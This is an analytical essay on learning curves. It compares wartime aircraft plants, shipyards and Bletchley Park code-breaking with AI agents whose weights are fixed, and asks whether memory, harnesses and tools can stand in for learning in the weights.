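# Organizational learning curves in human workforces and in AI instances with fixed weights

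## What is a learning curve, and what are fixed weights?

A learning curve is the fall in labour or cost per unit of output as total past output grows. Researchers have found learning curves in aircraft plants, shipyards, machine-tool works and semiconductor factories, and the common explanation is that people and organizations get better at a job by doing it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not obviously fit this pattern. A model's responses depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets in training and then normally leaves unchanged. While a human team usually becomes more productive over a year of work, a model can complete a million tasks without its weights changing.

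Goedecke writes in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that an employee who stays long enough becomes an expert in the company's own systems, whereas a model is always exactly as capable as when it was first used. This is right about the weights but too strong about the whole system a company runs, because the notes, tools and instructions around the model can change while the weights stay fixed. How far those other parts can make up for fixed weights is an open question. The human learning curve is the natural standard of comparison, since engineers have been measuring it for ninety years.

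### Wright's formula

The mathematics goes back to T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who published a study of airplane costs in 1936. Wright plotted cost against an airplane's number in the production sequence, as Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of Boeing's wartime bomber plant. The plots sloped downward and flattened out, and on logarithmic scales they became straight lines. A straight line on those scales means that labour per unit falls as a fixed power of the number built:

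h(n) = h(1) × n^(−b)

Here h(n) is the labour that the nth unit takes, h(1) is the labour for the first unit, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply the curve falls. Dividing the labour for unit 2n by the labour for unit n cancels h(1) and n and leaves 2^(−b). This is the progress ratio, the share of unit labour still needed after cumulative output doubles, so a lower ratio means faster improvement. The ratio is the same for every doubling, whether from 1 unit to 2 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

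On an 80% curve, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the hours per unit by 20%, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b ≈ 0.322. If unit 1 takes 100,000 hours, unit 2 takes 80,000, unit 4 takes 64,000 and unit 8 takes 51,200. Unit 1,000, almost ten doublings after unit 1, takes about 10,800 hours. Cutting that by 20% requires another 1,000 units, and the next 20% cut requires another 2,000. A plant making a steady 100 units a month would need ten months for the first cut and twenty for the second, so improvement slows in calendar time unless production keeps growing.

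Another version of the formula, also in use, gives different numbers. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a later literature review, Wright's hypothesis concerned the cumulative average, the average labour cost of all the airplanes built so far. Martin works through an 80% curve in this form, with the same exponent of −0.322. If the first two units average 80,000 hours, they took 160,000 in total, so unit 2 alone took 60,000, not 80,000. By unit 1,000 the average is about 10,800 hours, but the latest unit takes only about 7,300. Anyone comparing progress ratios across studies needs to know which version each study used.

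Wright based his straight line on little data by later standards, with one series of fewer than 150 airplanes and another of fewer than 40. He also didn't derive the formula from a theory of learning. Mishina calls its two main features, the power-law shape and the use of cumulative output on the horizontal axis, arbitrary in origin, although later researchers found that the formula fitted many industries well. Cumulative output is only a stand-in for experience. Some economists have used elapsed time instead, which makes sense if people improve by thinking about a problem as well as by repeating the work.

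Most of the data also cannot separate the effect of experience from the effect of scale. In a growing plant, cumulative output and the monthly rate of output rise together, and a larger plant may be cheaper per unit for reasons unrelated to experience. A well-fitted curve therefore shows that unit labour fell as cumulative output rose, but not who or what had learned.

### Where an organization keeps its experience

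Wright did offer causes. Workers became more proficient, and fewer changes disrupted them. Better tooling and standard procedures let the plant employ less skilled labour. Machine setup time was spread over more airplanes. Mishina points out how closely this list follows Adam Smith, who in 1776 credited the division of labour with greater dexterity, less time lost switching between tasks, and the invention of machines.

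Set-up time can come off the list, since spreading a fixed amount of time over more airplanes involves no learning. The remaining causes suggest that experience can be stored in three places.

- **People.** A riveter with ten thousand joints behind them works faster and spoils fewer. This skill leaves when the riveter leaves.
- **Tools and written procedures.** Jigs, drawings, checklists and machine settings carry the results of past trial and error, and a newcomer can benefit from them without having lived through the trials.
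- **The way work is organized.** This covers who does which job, in what order, and whether parts arrive when someone needs them.

Smith's pin factory shows how much organization can matter. Ten workers divided about eighteen operations among themselves and made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that one of them working alone could not make 20. None of them had to be exceptionally skilled. But the example is not quite a case of learning, because an owner who already knew the arrangement could have adopted it on the first day. Organization counts as stored experience only to the extent that people had to discover it by producing things.

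Wright's remark about less skilled labour implies that experience can move out of people and into tools, so that a plant becomes more productive while its average worker becomes less skilled. Later writers have split along this line. Mishina reports that some treat cumulative output as a measure of shop-floor workers' practice, while others treat it as a measure of the feedback that engineers have received about the process and the product.

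Where the human gain was stored matters a great deal for AI. If most of it was in workers' skills and knowledge, a system with fixed weights lacks the main place to store it. If most of it was in tooling, documents and workflow, fixed weights don't rule out a similar gain, because files and programs can change without changing the model that uses them.

### What is fixed in a model

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, describes a neural network as a set of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random. In training, a program runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights, step by step, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Developers then usually adjust the weights further so that the model behaves acceptably, for instance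 by training it on human ratings of its answers. After release the weights are fixed, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on them.

A model with fixed weights can still behave differently from one use to the next, because its output depends on both its weights, W, and the text it is given, C. The probability of a response y is therefore written P(y | C, W). W stays the same during use, but C changes constantly. A model that fails at a task when given only the request may succeed once C includes a worked example or the error message from its last attempt.

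That text must fit in the context window, the amount a model can take into account at one time. The window has to hold the instructions, the conversation, any documents, the results of the model's actions and whatever the model has written so far. According to Transformer, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold roughly 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels. In-context learning is improvement that comes from information in the window, with no change to the weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020.

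An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context. A company can run thousands of instances from a single set of weights. Each starts with everything the model acquired in training, which gives it a large advantage over a new graduate. But what one instance works out while running doesn't reach another unless a person or program transfers it.

The harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, carries information forward. When an instance writes a request to run code, the harness runs the code, puts the result into the context and has the model continue. The harness may also save notes to a memory system, which consists of files or a database outside the weights. Transformer gives the example of Claude, which appears to remember its users because the product keeps chat information in a separate database and consults it when needed.

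An AI agent, which is a model working through a task with tools, therefore has five parts that could in principle change during use:

| Part | What can change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing, if they are fixed; the numbers themselves, if the developer keeps training during use | Until further training alters them |
| Context | The text of the current task, including results and corrections | Until the session ends or the harness trims the text |
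| Memory | Notes and records of earlier attempts | Until a person or program deletes them |
| Harness | Instructions, checks, the order of steps, the division of work among instances | Until someone revises it |
| Tools | Programs the agent can run, including ones it has written | As long as someone keeps them |

A rough comparison with a factory is helpful. Memory and tools correspond to jigs and written procedures, and the harness corresponds to the organization of work. Weights are the nearest thing to a worker's trained skill. The context has no good counterpart on the shop floor, but the closest is what a worker has in mind during a single job.

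### What counts as learning

People disagree about whether changes outside the weights count as learning. Goedecke says they do not. On this view, an AI system that writes notes to itself is like the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

The comparison describes the model fairly, but as a standard for productivity it would exclude too much. A drilling jig is not a memory in anyone's head either, yet the hours it saves show up in Wright's curve, which measures labour per unit regardless of where the saving came from. A comparable measure for AI is the gain, which is a system's score with its past experience minus its score when it starts each task without that experience. A file of notes produces a gain only if it raises the score, regardless of how long the file is or what the process is called.

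Continual learning, in this broad sense, means persistent improvement from experience during use, whichever part of the system produces it. The narrower case, in which the weights themselves change, is called continual weight updates. Goedecke observes that such updates are mechanically simple, since a developer can just keep feeding new material through the existing training process. Making the model better this way is hard, and one known hazard is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses older abilities when it trains on new material. Developers also periodically replace their models with newly trained ones, which may have trained on records of their predecessors' work, so "fixed" describes one model between releases, not a company's products over several years.

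### Why it matters for alignment research

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. AI systems may soon do much of this work. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have AI systems taking on more of the safety effort as they improve. Cotra argues that this approach needs a window of perhaps six months or a year in which the systems are capable enough to change safety research but not yet too powerful to control. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of success and many ways to fail, as he writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

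The supply of AI labour is already large. According to figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday by November. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs.

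Headcounts like these are a poor guide to output when one workforce improves on the job and another does not. Suppose two workforces each need 100,000 hours for their first unit. On an 80% curve, the first thousand units take about 16 million hours in total. With no improvement they take 100 million, so the workforce that does not learn would have to be more than six times as large to finish at the same time. This illustration assumes identical units, which research does not have, and an equal start. AI instances may start well ahead. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, produced better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. An instance that began at 10,800 hours per unit and never improved would remain faster than the human team until the team had completed a thousand units.

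In the scenario that Chan and colleagues analyse, most of the improvement comes from AI systems helping to build better successors. This learning happens through new weights, and they note that a training run can take three months or more. Between models, an instance working on an alignment problem can improve only through its context, memory, harness and tools.

Writers on AI safety often cite wartime and industrial precedents when they argue for expanding the field rapidly. *Industrializing a small field*, a forum post from August 2026, uses the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as a model for turning AI safety from a community into an industry. Its advice is about recruiting senior human scientists. *Manhattan project for aligned AI* describes a hypothetical project with dozens of top AI scientists and a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

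*Building AI Research Fleets* compares fleets of specialized research agents to the assembly lines that replaced craftsmen. It recommends good, up-to-date documentation so that the agents have the context they need. The post also points out that factories had to develop new management techniques, quality control and training programmes before assembly lines worked well.

In a wartime surge of this kind, the number of workers grew, and both the workers and the plants improved as production continued. At Boeing's Seattle factory, by Mishina's figures, the direct labour in each B-17 bomber fell by almost nine-tenths in three years. Extra AI instances can reproduce the growth in numbers. Whether they can also reproduce the improvement depends on how much of the fall in labour came from experience, and on which of the three stores held that experience.

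## How much did aircraft factories gain from experience, and what held the gain?

Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle is one of the closest things in industrial history to a controlled experiment on learning. From 1941 to 1944 it made almost nothing but the B-17, a four-engined heavy bomber, for one customer, the US government. Officials kept detailed records to keep manufacturers from profiting from the war. Mishina used those records and a 1946 Army Air Forces study, which drew on interviews with Boeing staff, to work out what caused the plant's learning curve.

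The first five production airplanes, which Boeing delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, or about 71 years of one person's work. Direct labour here covers the people who made and assembled the parts, including subcontractors' workers, but not planners, buyers or managers. Monthly output rose to 100 airplanes in July 1942, 200 in May 1943 and 362 in March 1944. By August 1944 each airplane took 15,316 hours. Fitting Wright's formula to forty months of deliveries gives an exponent b of 0.472, which means that hours per airplane fell by 27.9% with each doubling of cumulative output.

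That curve accounts for about 92% of the variation in the logarithm of labour hours. But throughout 1944 its errors depart systematically from zero instead of scattering around it, which suggests that the formula leaves something out.

### Scale, outside experience, design and skill

Scale is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss, but Mishina argues against it from the timing of Boeing's investment. The company added $17.4 million of fixed assets at Plant No. 2 between 1940 and 1945, with 69% in place by the end of 1941 and 96% a year later. Its toolmakers had finished most of the 70,000 dies and jigs in time for mass production of the first large model, the B-17E. By May 1942 Boeing had a plant meant for 75 airplanes a month. The plant eventually produced 362 a month, though Boeing had added little except warehouse space and a few small leased workshops. A bigger factory therefore cannot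 explain the later fall in labor hours per airplane. Bigger batches cannot explain it either, because batch size jumped from 100 to 200 airplanes while the hours fell smoothly.

The economist Ross Thomson, whose comment appeared alongside the study, accepted this argument for the period after mid-1942 but not for the months before, when new equipment was still coming into use. Thomson thought it likely that Boeing was also learning mass production from other firms in those months. By Thomson's figures, labour productivity grew about 14% a month until mid-1942 and about 4% a month afterwards. Compounding 14% over nine months takes the hours per airplane from 142,837 to roughly 44,000. By that estimate, the plant had made more than three-quarters of its saving in hours by the time the equipment was fully in place. New equipment cannot easily explain the further fall of about two-thirds, to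 15,316 hours.

Experience from elsewhere is a weaker explanation for the gain. In the 25 years before the war, Boeing had built only about 2,100 airplanes, and few of them were metal or close to the size of a B-17. When the aircraft makers Douglas and Vega began building the same bomber under licence, Plant No. 2 gave them help rather than receiving it.

The airplane didn't get easier to build either. Engineers made 155 changes to the B-17E, 760 to the next model and 634 to the last. Most were made in response to requests from the battlefield, and they tended to add guns and armour, so the later airplanes were if anything more work to build. Army inspectors in the plant checked each airplane before accepting it, and Mishina found no source that reported a decline in quality.

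That leaves the skill of the workers, which is what many people mean by learning by doing. The number of direct workers at Boeing rose from 9,972 in August 1941 to a peak of 21,083 in February 1942. After that, people left at least as fast as Boeing could hire them, and the number stayed around 17,000 for the rest of the programme. The skilled craftsmen who had built the early B-17s enlisted or became supervisors. Boeing lowered its hiring standards, and the number of women it employed rose from fewer than 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. The plant set its productivity record mostly with people who had held a factory job for only a year or two.

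These facts are strong evidence that craft skill did not hold most of the gain, but they do not rule out individual learning. Practice lowers a plant's average hours over time only if the average worker becomes more experienced. In February 1942, more than half of the direct workers had been at the plant for six months or less. Two years later, a workforce with a year or two of experience may well have been faster at its own narrow jobs, even though it knew far less about building airplanes than the craftsmen had. Mishina gives no figures for average length of service, so we can't tell whether the average worker had become more experienced. Craftsmen who became supervisors could also pass on some of their knowledge.

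Workers also contributed through Boeing's suggestion scheme. In 1944 they made 12,493 proposals, and the company adopted 2,380. Such improvements stayed in the plant when the workers who proposed them left.

### What did change

Mishina divides a worker's paid time into productive work, unproductive work such as moving and inspecting parts, and waiting, and attributes most of the saving to reductions in the last two. This is an inference from how the plant ran, because the study has no breakdown of how workers spent their hours, but several changes support it.

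One source of the gain was that parts fitted better. Assembly took about 80% of direct labour, and much of that went into correcting parts that did not fit. The B-17 needed tolerances as tight as 0.005 inches. Boeing's superintendent of tooling described a worker who, when a machine broke down, carried on with a hand tool to keep to the schedule, which caused trouble for the assemblers further along. Nobody had written down what to do when the machine failed. The plant reduced such errors with illustrated instructions, templates and better procedures for developing tools.

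Boeing also divided the airplane into smaller pieces. It had begun the B-17E with roughly fifty subassemblies, such as the forward fuselage. Crews built each one in a fixed jig, and an overhead crane then carried it to the next section. As the production schedule rose, managers split the work further, which let more people work on one airplane at once without getting in each other's way.

Dividing production more finely made the plant easier to disrupt. A finished piece could not be left hanging from a crane, so it could not move until the next section had an empty jig. If one section fell behind, the gap was visible at once and neighbouring sections soon had no work. Keeping everything moving took a lot of planning. The purchasing staff who tracked outside parts grew from 6 people to 130 at the peak. Production planning and control grew from 200 people in January 1939 to 2,960 in January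 1945, although the 1945 figure includes staff working on the newer B-29 bomber.

The learning curve somewhat overstates the saving in total labour because direct labour excludes the planners' time. The overstatement is small for this department. If 2,960 people each worked 200 hours a month, their time would come to about 1,600 hours for each of the peak month's 362 airplanes.

The result of all this was speed. The average time from an airplane's first entry into the plant to its exit fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.88 months in 1943 and 0.48 months in 1944. A simple identity shows why this mattered so much in a building with no spare floor:

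airplanes in progress = time in the plant × airplanes finished per month

To produce 362 airplanes a month, the plant would have had to hold about 536 unfinished airplanes if each spent 1.48 months there, but at 0.48 months each it had to hold only about 174. Moving airplanes through faster was the only way to get that much output from the space.

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, stored know-how in hardware, with permanent steel dies, elaborate fixtures and moving conveyors that largely determined how the work would go. The plant was very efficient once it ran properly, but engineers needed a long time to work out the details, and the war ended before it reached peak capacity. Boeing had less specialized equipment and relied more on procedures and coordination. It could start sooner and keep improving, but it needed people who knew how to run the system.

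### Three ways to measure experience

If the learning was in how managers ran the plant, cumulative output may be the wrong measure of it. Mishina compared three measures: the time since production began, the total number of airplanes built, and the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. A hypothetical plant whose production rises and then falls shows how they differ.

| Month | Output | Elapsed time | Cumulative output | Highest output yet |
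|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 30 |

Measuring experience by elapsed time allows for learning by thinking, while cumulative output counts every airplane as equally instructive, even the thousandth one built in exactly the same way. Highest output to date rises only when the plant produces faster than it ever has. The rationale for using it is that a plant must find and fix new bottlenecks to reach a higher rate, and that the fixes remain when production slows.

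Mishina put each measure into the same equation:

log h = c + α log k + β log X + γ log E

Here h is labour hours per airplane, k is capital per hour of labour, X is the current month's output and E is experience. Elapsed time enters without a logarithm. The X term captures economies of scale, which disappear if output falls, while the E term captures the gains from experience that the plant keeps even then.

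All three versions fit closely, but the equations that use elapsed time or cumulative output predict too few hours whenever actual hours stop falling, because both measures keep growing even then. With highest output, the errors show no clear pattern. When the equation includes both cumulative output and highest output, the coefficient on cumulative output shrinks from −0.291 to −0.052, too small to distinguish from zero, while the coefficient on highest output is −0.444.

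Between September 1941 and August 1944, highest output rose more than 17-fold, which Mishina estimates would alone have cut labour hours by 77.5%. Current output rose 52-fold, which would alone have cut them by 65%. Because the two effects multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where highest output accounts for about three-fifths of the predicted fall and current output (scale) for about two-fifths. Even in the study most often cited for learning inside an aircraft plant, a large part of the fall came from scale rather than learning.

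The cutback at the end of the programme makes it possible to separate the effect of scale from the rest of the gain. In December 1944 Boeing delivered 100 airplanes at 21,357 labour hours each, 39% more hours than in August. If the gain had come only from scale, hours per airplane should have returned to their level at similar rates of output during the build-up, but they stayed well below it. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, puts the labour in a Seattle B-17 at 35,400 hours in January 1943, when monthly output was between 100 and 200. Almost two years later the plant was building no more airplanes a month than that but used about 40% less labour on each, so it had lost only the part of the gain that depended on volume.

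The evidence that highest output is the right measure of experience is weaker than the evidence that the plant kept something. Highest output and current output had a correlation of 0.996 during the first 31 months, so they can hardly be distinguished except in the last nine months. In most of those months Boeing was converting the plant to the B-29, which alone could have raised hours per airplane. The timing also fits highest output poorly. Output peaked at 362 airplanes in March 1944, so highest output stopped rising then, but hours per airplane kept falling until August, when output was down to about 260.

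Ross Thomson raised the further difficulty that cause may run the other way. Managers who find a better way to organize the work will get more airplanes out of the plant and use fewer hours on each. Record output would then be a sign that learning had already happened.

### Did other plants improve in the same way?

Other factories also improved. *The Production Record* lists seven plants where labour per airplane fell between January 1943 and January 1944, by 28% for the B-25 bomber at Inglewood at the low end and 59% for the P-47 fighter at Farmingdale at the high end. Across the industry, airframe output per employee per working day rose from 1.05 pounds in July 1941 to 2.70 pounds in July 1944. Labour per pound therefore fell by about 61%, well short of the nine-tenths fall at Boeing.

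Studies that compare many plants are harder to interpret because the government did not assign contracts at random. In *Learning by Necessity* (2023), Ilzetzki examined 61 American aircraft plants and found that those with the most cumulative output in May 1945 had already been the most productive sixteen months earlier. The military sent more orders to plants that it expected to deliver quickly. High productivity therefore led to high cumulative output, but an ordinary learning curve attributes the whole correlation to experience.

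Ilzetzki got round the problem by using changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers and fewer training aircraft, bomber plants tended to get more orders however efficient they were. Ilzetzki predicted demand on each production line from the output of all other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. An extra 1% of predicted demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1% within a year. Total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, rose by a similar amount, so extra floor space does not explain the gain.

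Plants that were already close to capacity improved most. Ilzetzki divided the plants in half by how fully they used their facilities around the clock early in the war. For the same increase in demand, the busier half gained 60% more in output per hour than the other half, and twice as much in total factor productivity. The busier plants were older on average, but the difference remained after controlling for age. A plausible reason is that full plants had more incentive to find better methods, because they couldn't meet new orders by adding a shift.

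Ilzetzki also searched newspapers and company reports for the first mention of each new mass-production technique at each plant. Plants that had built more airplanes later adopted more techniques, but only if they had been running near capacity. After demand rose, the busier plants also shifted about ten percentage points more of their labour hours to outside workshops. This fits what Mishina found in Seattle, where a plant under extreme pressure to produce reorganized repeatedly. Ilzetzki's results are better evidence for the effect of pressure than of experience, though, because current and cumulative output move so closely together that Ilzetzki could not cleanly separate them.

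Cumulative output plays a larger role in the broadest comparison than in Mishina's analysis. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, assembled 152 monthly series of labour hours for American aircraft, ships and vehicles. Wartime production rose, levelled off and fell, which let them partly separate the effects of experience and time. Each doubling of cumulative output was associated with about 14% less labour per unit. Labour per unit also fell by roughly 2% a month regardless of how much a plant had built. Current output made almost no difference.

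Mishina's finding that learning stopped when production fell does not hold generally in these data. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet labour per vehicle kept falling. The results from the end of the B-17 programme probably reflect disruption from the B-29 conversion as well as any general rule about experience.

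### When investment looks like learning

The Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers during the war, was for decades the other textbook case. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall in labour per ship largely to production experience. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used National Archives records to obtain better data on investment in the yards and data on the quality of the ships, both of which earlier work had lacked. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to the new investment figures, and part of the measured gain in productivity had come at the expense of quality. Lafond and colleagues summarize the result as showing that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the improvement came from additional capital.

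A little algebra shows how easily this can happen. Suppose that output Q depends on capital K and labour L in a standard way:

Q = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

A stands for everything that makes capital and labour together more productive, including know-how. Dividing labour by output gives the hours per unit:

L/Q = (1/A) × (K/L)^(−1/3)

If A stays constant, doubling the capital per worker multiplies the hours per unit by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79. Even if no one learned anything, a shipyard that doubled its capital per worker each time its cumulative output doubled would follow Wright's 80% curve almost exactly.

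A decline in quality can have a similar effect, since a yard that takes less care over each ship uses fewer hours. Plant No. 2 is a better case than the shipyards on both counts. Capital per hour of labour changed relatively little there after the first few months, and the Army's inspections and the bomber's combat record make a hidden decline in quality unlikely.

### How much was experience, and who had it?

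Across the wartime labour series, Lafond and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall in hours to experience and one-third to the passage of time. Experience explains less of the fall in total cost. It accounts for about 40% of the decline in unit cost in a separate set of 523 military products, and a little under half of the decline in the Army's contract prices. These shares probably overstate the effect of experience because the data contain no direct measure of investment. If a plant bought more equipment as its output grew, the benefit could appear as experience. The two-thirds figure for labour hours is therefore better read as an upper estimate than a central one.

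No study here measures how much of the gain individual assembly workers held. At Boeing their share was probably small, because the best results came after most of the skilled workers had left, and because much of the saving seems to have come from having fewer parts that didn't fit and less waiting. There is similar evidence from wartime shipbuilding. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1945 study in which rates of improvement differed more between yards than between types of vessel within a yard, which suggests that management mattered a good deal.

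Mishina concludes that the production system held the gain, but the people who did the learning were the managers who ran production control, purchasing and scheduling. Some of what they learned went into templates and written procedures. The rest was judgement about what to do when the flow of production broke down, and it is much less clear that anyone could have written that down. When Boeing began mass production of the B-29 at plants in Renton and Wichita, it sent them engineering documents and a core group of experienced staff from Plant No. 2. Boeing would have had little reason to move those people during a labour shortage if the documents alone had been enough. This judgement is the part of the human gain that a file of notes is least likely to reproduce for AI instances.

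One plant cannot show how large that remainder usually is. Boeing had chosen a flexible method that relied heavily on coordination. Ford had built more of its knowledge into its tooling, so a study of Willow Run might have found most of the gain there. Boeing's circumstances were also unusual. It had a new product, a customer who would take every airplane it could build, a shortage of labour and a building it could not easily enlarge. Ross Thomson thought that each of these conditions occurs elsewhere but that their combination explains why the plant improved so fast.

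## Did Bletchley Park and research laboratories improve in the same way?

Building the same bomber thousands of times is a favourable case for a learning curve, and research is much less repetitive. Wartime code-breaking lies between the two. The staff of Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking headquarters, had new puzzles of a familiar kind to solve every day, and they kept unusually good statistics on their work.

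Hut 6 at Bletchley Park broke the Enigma messages of the German army and air force. Enigma was a portable cipher machine with rotating wheels and a plugboard. German forces ran many networks, each with its own daily settings, and Hut 6 called each series of settings a key. A break meant recovering one key's settings for one day, after which clerks could decode that day's messages on the network.

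The 6812th Signal Security Detachment, the American army unit that operated ten of Bletchley's machines, described the procedure in *The US 6812 Bombe Report 1944* (1945). A code-breaker began with a crib, a guess at the wording of part of a message, and drew a diagram of how the guessed letters linked to the intercepted ones. Operators plugged the diagram into a bombe, an electromechanical machine that tested it against all 17,576 positions of three wheels in a single run. The bombe stopped wherever the guess was consistent with the settings, and a colleague checked the stop on another machine. The Germans' daily key sheet specified which three of the five wheels to use and in what order, so a full search covered sixty arrangements.

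### What raised the number of breaks

The section's internal history, *The History of Hut 6*, gives monthly totals of 79 breaks in 1941, 160 and later 241 in 1942, 412 in mid-1943, 717 by the spring of 1944 and 945 that summer. Much of this twelvefold rise in about three years had little to do with anyone getting better at code-breaking.

One reason is that there was more to break. Between early 1942 and the summer of 1944, the number of message parts that British stations intercepted rose from 64,000 to 140,000 a month. The Germans also divided their traffic among more keys. According to *The History of Hut 6*, Hut 6 had broken 8 different keys at least once by the end of 1940, 25 by the end of 1941, 61 by the end of 1942, 108 by the end of 1943 and 170 by the end of 1944. Each new key in daily use added up to thirty possible breaks a month.

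Bletchley Park could also decode more messages by adding staff, without anyone learning anything new about Enigma. In October 1941, Alan Turing and three colleagues bypassed their managers and wrote to Winston Churchill, in a letter reproduced in The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill’s help from Bletchley Park*. They said they had plenty of bombes but too few people. Hut 6 had been unable to decode all of its Middle Eastern traffic since May because it lacked about twenty trained typists. Churchill ordered that they get what they needed.

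The supply of machines then grew even faster. There were 16 bombes in operation at the end of 1941, 49 a year later, 99 at the end of 1943 and 192 at the end of 1944. These figures come from *Historical background*, an edited version of the bombe section's report on its wartime work. The staff who operated and maintained the machines grew from 630 at the end of 1942 to 1,939 when the war in Europe ended.

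In the second half of 1944, Allied troops also began to capture German key sheets in large numbers, which gave Hut 6 some keys it did not have to break. Nobody can now confidently subtract these from the totals, because the section's key books did not mark which keys had been captured.

Better methods did contribute, and an SS key called Orange shows how much one discovery could help. In April 1942 Hut 6 solved a simple figure code that the Germans used for daily reports from concentration camps. German clerks derived each day's figure code from part of that day's Orange plugboard settings, so solving the figure code gave Hut 6 a head start on Orange. From May 1942 to January 1943, Hut 6 broke Orange on an average of 19 days a month.

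### How the Germans took some of it back

Early in 1943 the Germans moved those returns from radio to landlines. The average for Orange dropped to 7 days a month between February and August. Part of what the code-breakers knew was no longer of any use, although they had forgotten nothing and were no less skilled. A jig that works in an aircraft factory this month will normally work next month, but the Germans could make Hut 6's best tools obsolete, usually without knowing that the tools existed.

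By late 1944 this was widespread. New procedures stopped German operators from choosing predictable message settings, which Hut 6 had often used to break the cipher. The Germans also encoded their call signs. More stations used a rewirable reflector, the component that sends the current back through the wheels. The 6812th Signal Security Detachment reported that five mathematicians usually needed about two weeks to work out the new wiring, and the Germans changed it every ten days. Monthly breaks fell to 478 that winter, about half the summer's figure.

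The bombes were busier than ever in those months. In July and August 1944 they completed about 14,000 jobs a month for Hut 6 on the standard machines, or roughly 15 for each break. In the winter they completed more than 20,000 a month, or over 40 for each break. These ratios are approximate because Hut 6 also made breaks by hand, from captured documents and on special high-speed machines. Even so, the machine work for a typical break appears to have nearly tripled in about half a year.

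A slower decline had started earlier. The bombe section counted jobs differently from Hut 6, and its totals were much smaller. It recorded how many jobs "came up", meaning that the bombe found the settings. Its yearly figures fit its final total only if those up to 1943 are running totals. If they are, 64% of jobs came up in 1942, 59% in 1943, 55% in 1944 and 51% in the last months of the war.

German precautions are one explanation for the decline, and the growth in the number of machines is another. When bombes were scarce, Hut 6 ran only its better guesses. In 1943 it decided that Orange was not worth the machine time of a full attack. A year later it had enough spare capacity to run message after message with an opening phrase that it knew was unlikely to be right, in the hope of breaking one or two days. One would expect the success rate to fall as Hut 6 tried worse guesses.

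### How well the bombes ran

Breaks are a poor measure of how much Bletchley learned because they depended so heavily on the Germans. How well Bletchley ran the bombes is a better measure because the work was repetitive and largely under British control. From May 1943, the outstations that housed the machines sent daily records of when each job arrived, how many runs it took, when it finished and when operators cleared the machine for the next job.

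Dividing a month's jobs by the number of bombes in action and the number of days gives the output of one bombe in one day. For September 1943 the sum is:

7,136 jobs ÷ (62 bombes × 30 days) = 3.84 jobs per bombe per day

The same calculation for later months, from the tables in *The History of Hut 6*, shows a clear improvement.

| Month | Standard bombes in action | Jobs completed | Jobs per bombe per day | Runs per bombe per day | Runs per job |
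|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1943 | 62 | 7,136 | 3.8 | 37 | 9.7 |
| March 1944 | 64 | 9,097 | 4.6 | 36 | 7.9 |
| October 1944 | 115 | 19,064 | 5.3 | 47 | 8.7 |
| December 1944 | 128 | 20,887 | 5.3 | 51 | 9.8 |
| March 1945 | 129 | 24,584 | 6.1 | 55 | 9.0 |

From September 1943, jobs per bombe rose 37% by December 1944 and 60% by March 1945. In April they fell back to 5.7, which the history attributes to difficult jobs and the general confusion of the war's last weeks.

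Runs are a fairer unit than jobs because some jobs needed many more runs than others. Counting runs also dates the improvement later. Until March 1944 each bombe did about the same number of runs a day as it had in September, and more jobs were completed only because they needed fewer runs on average. Almost all of the increase in daily runs per bombe came during the following year.

Given that timing, the machines may have improved rather than the people. Bombes with a new type of relay began to arrive at the end of January 1944, and by the end of the war they made up about half of the standard machines. Jackson's *Bombe Speed* gives a minimum of 10.4 minutes for a run without stops on either type, if the mechanism that advanced the slower wheels worked at the same rate in both. *Historical background* gives 16 minutes for early 1943, so the machines may have become faster.

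By a rough calculation, new bombes could account for much of the increase in runs. If they made up half of the machines in March 1945 and the old ones still did 36 runs a day, the new ones would have had to do about 74 to produce the overall average of 55. That is possible, since the American unit averaged 73 a few weeks later.

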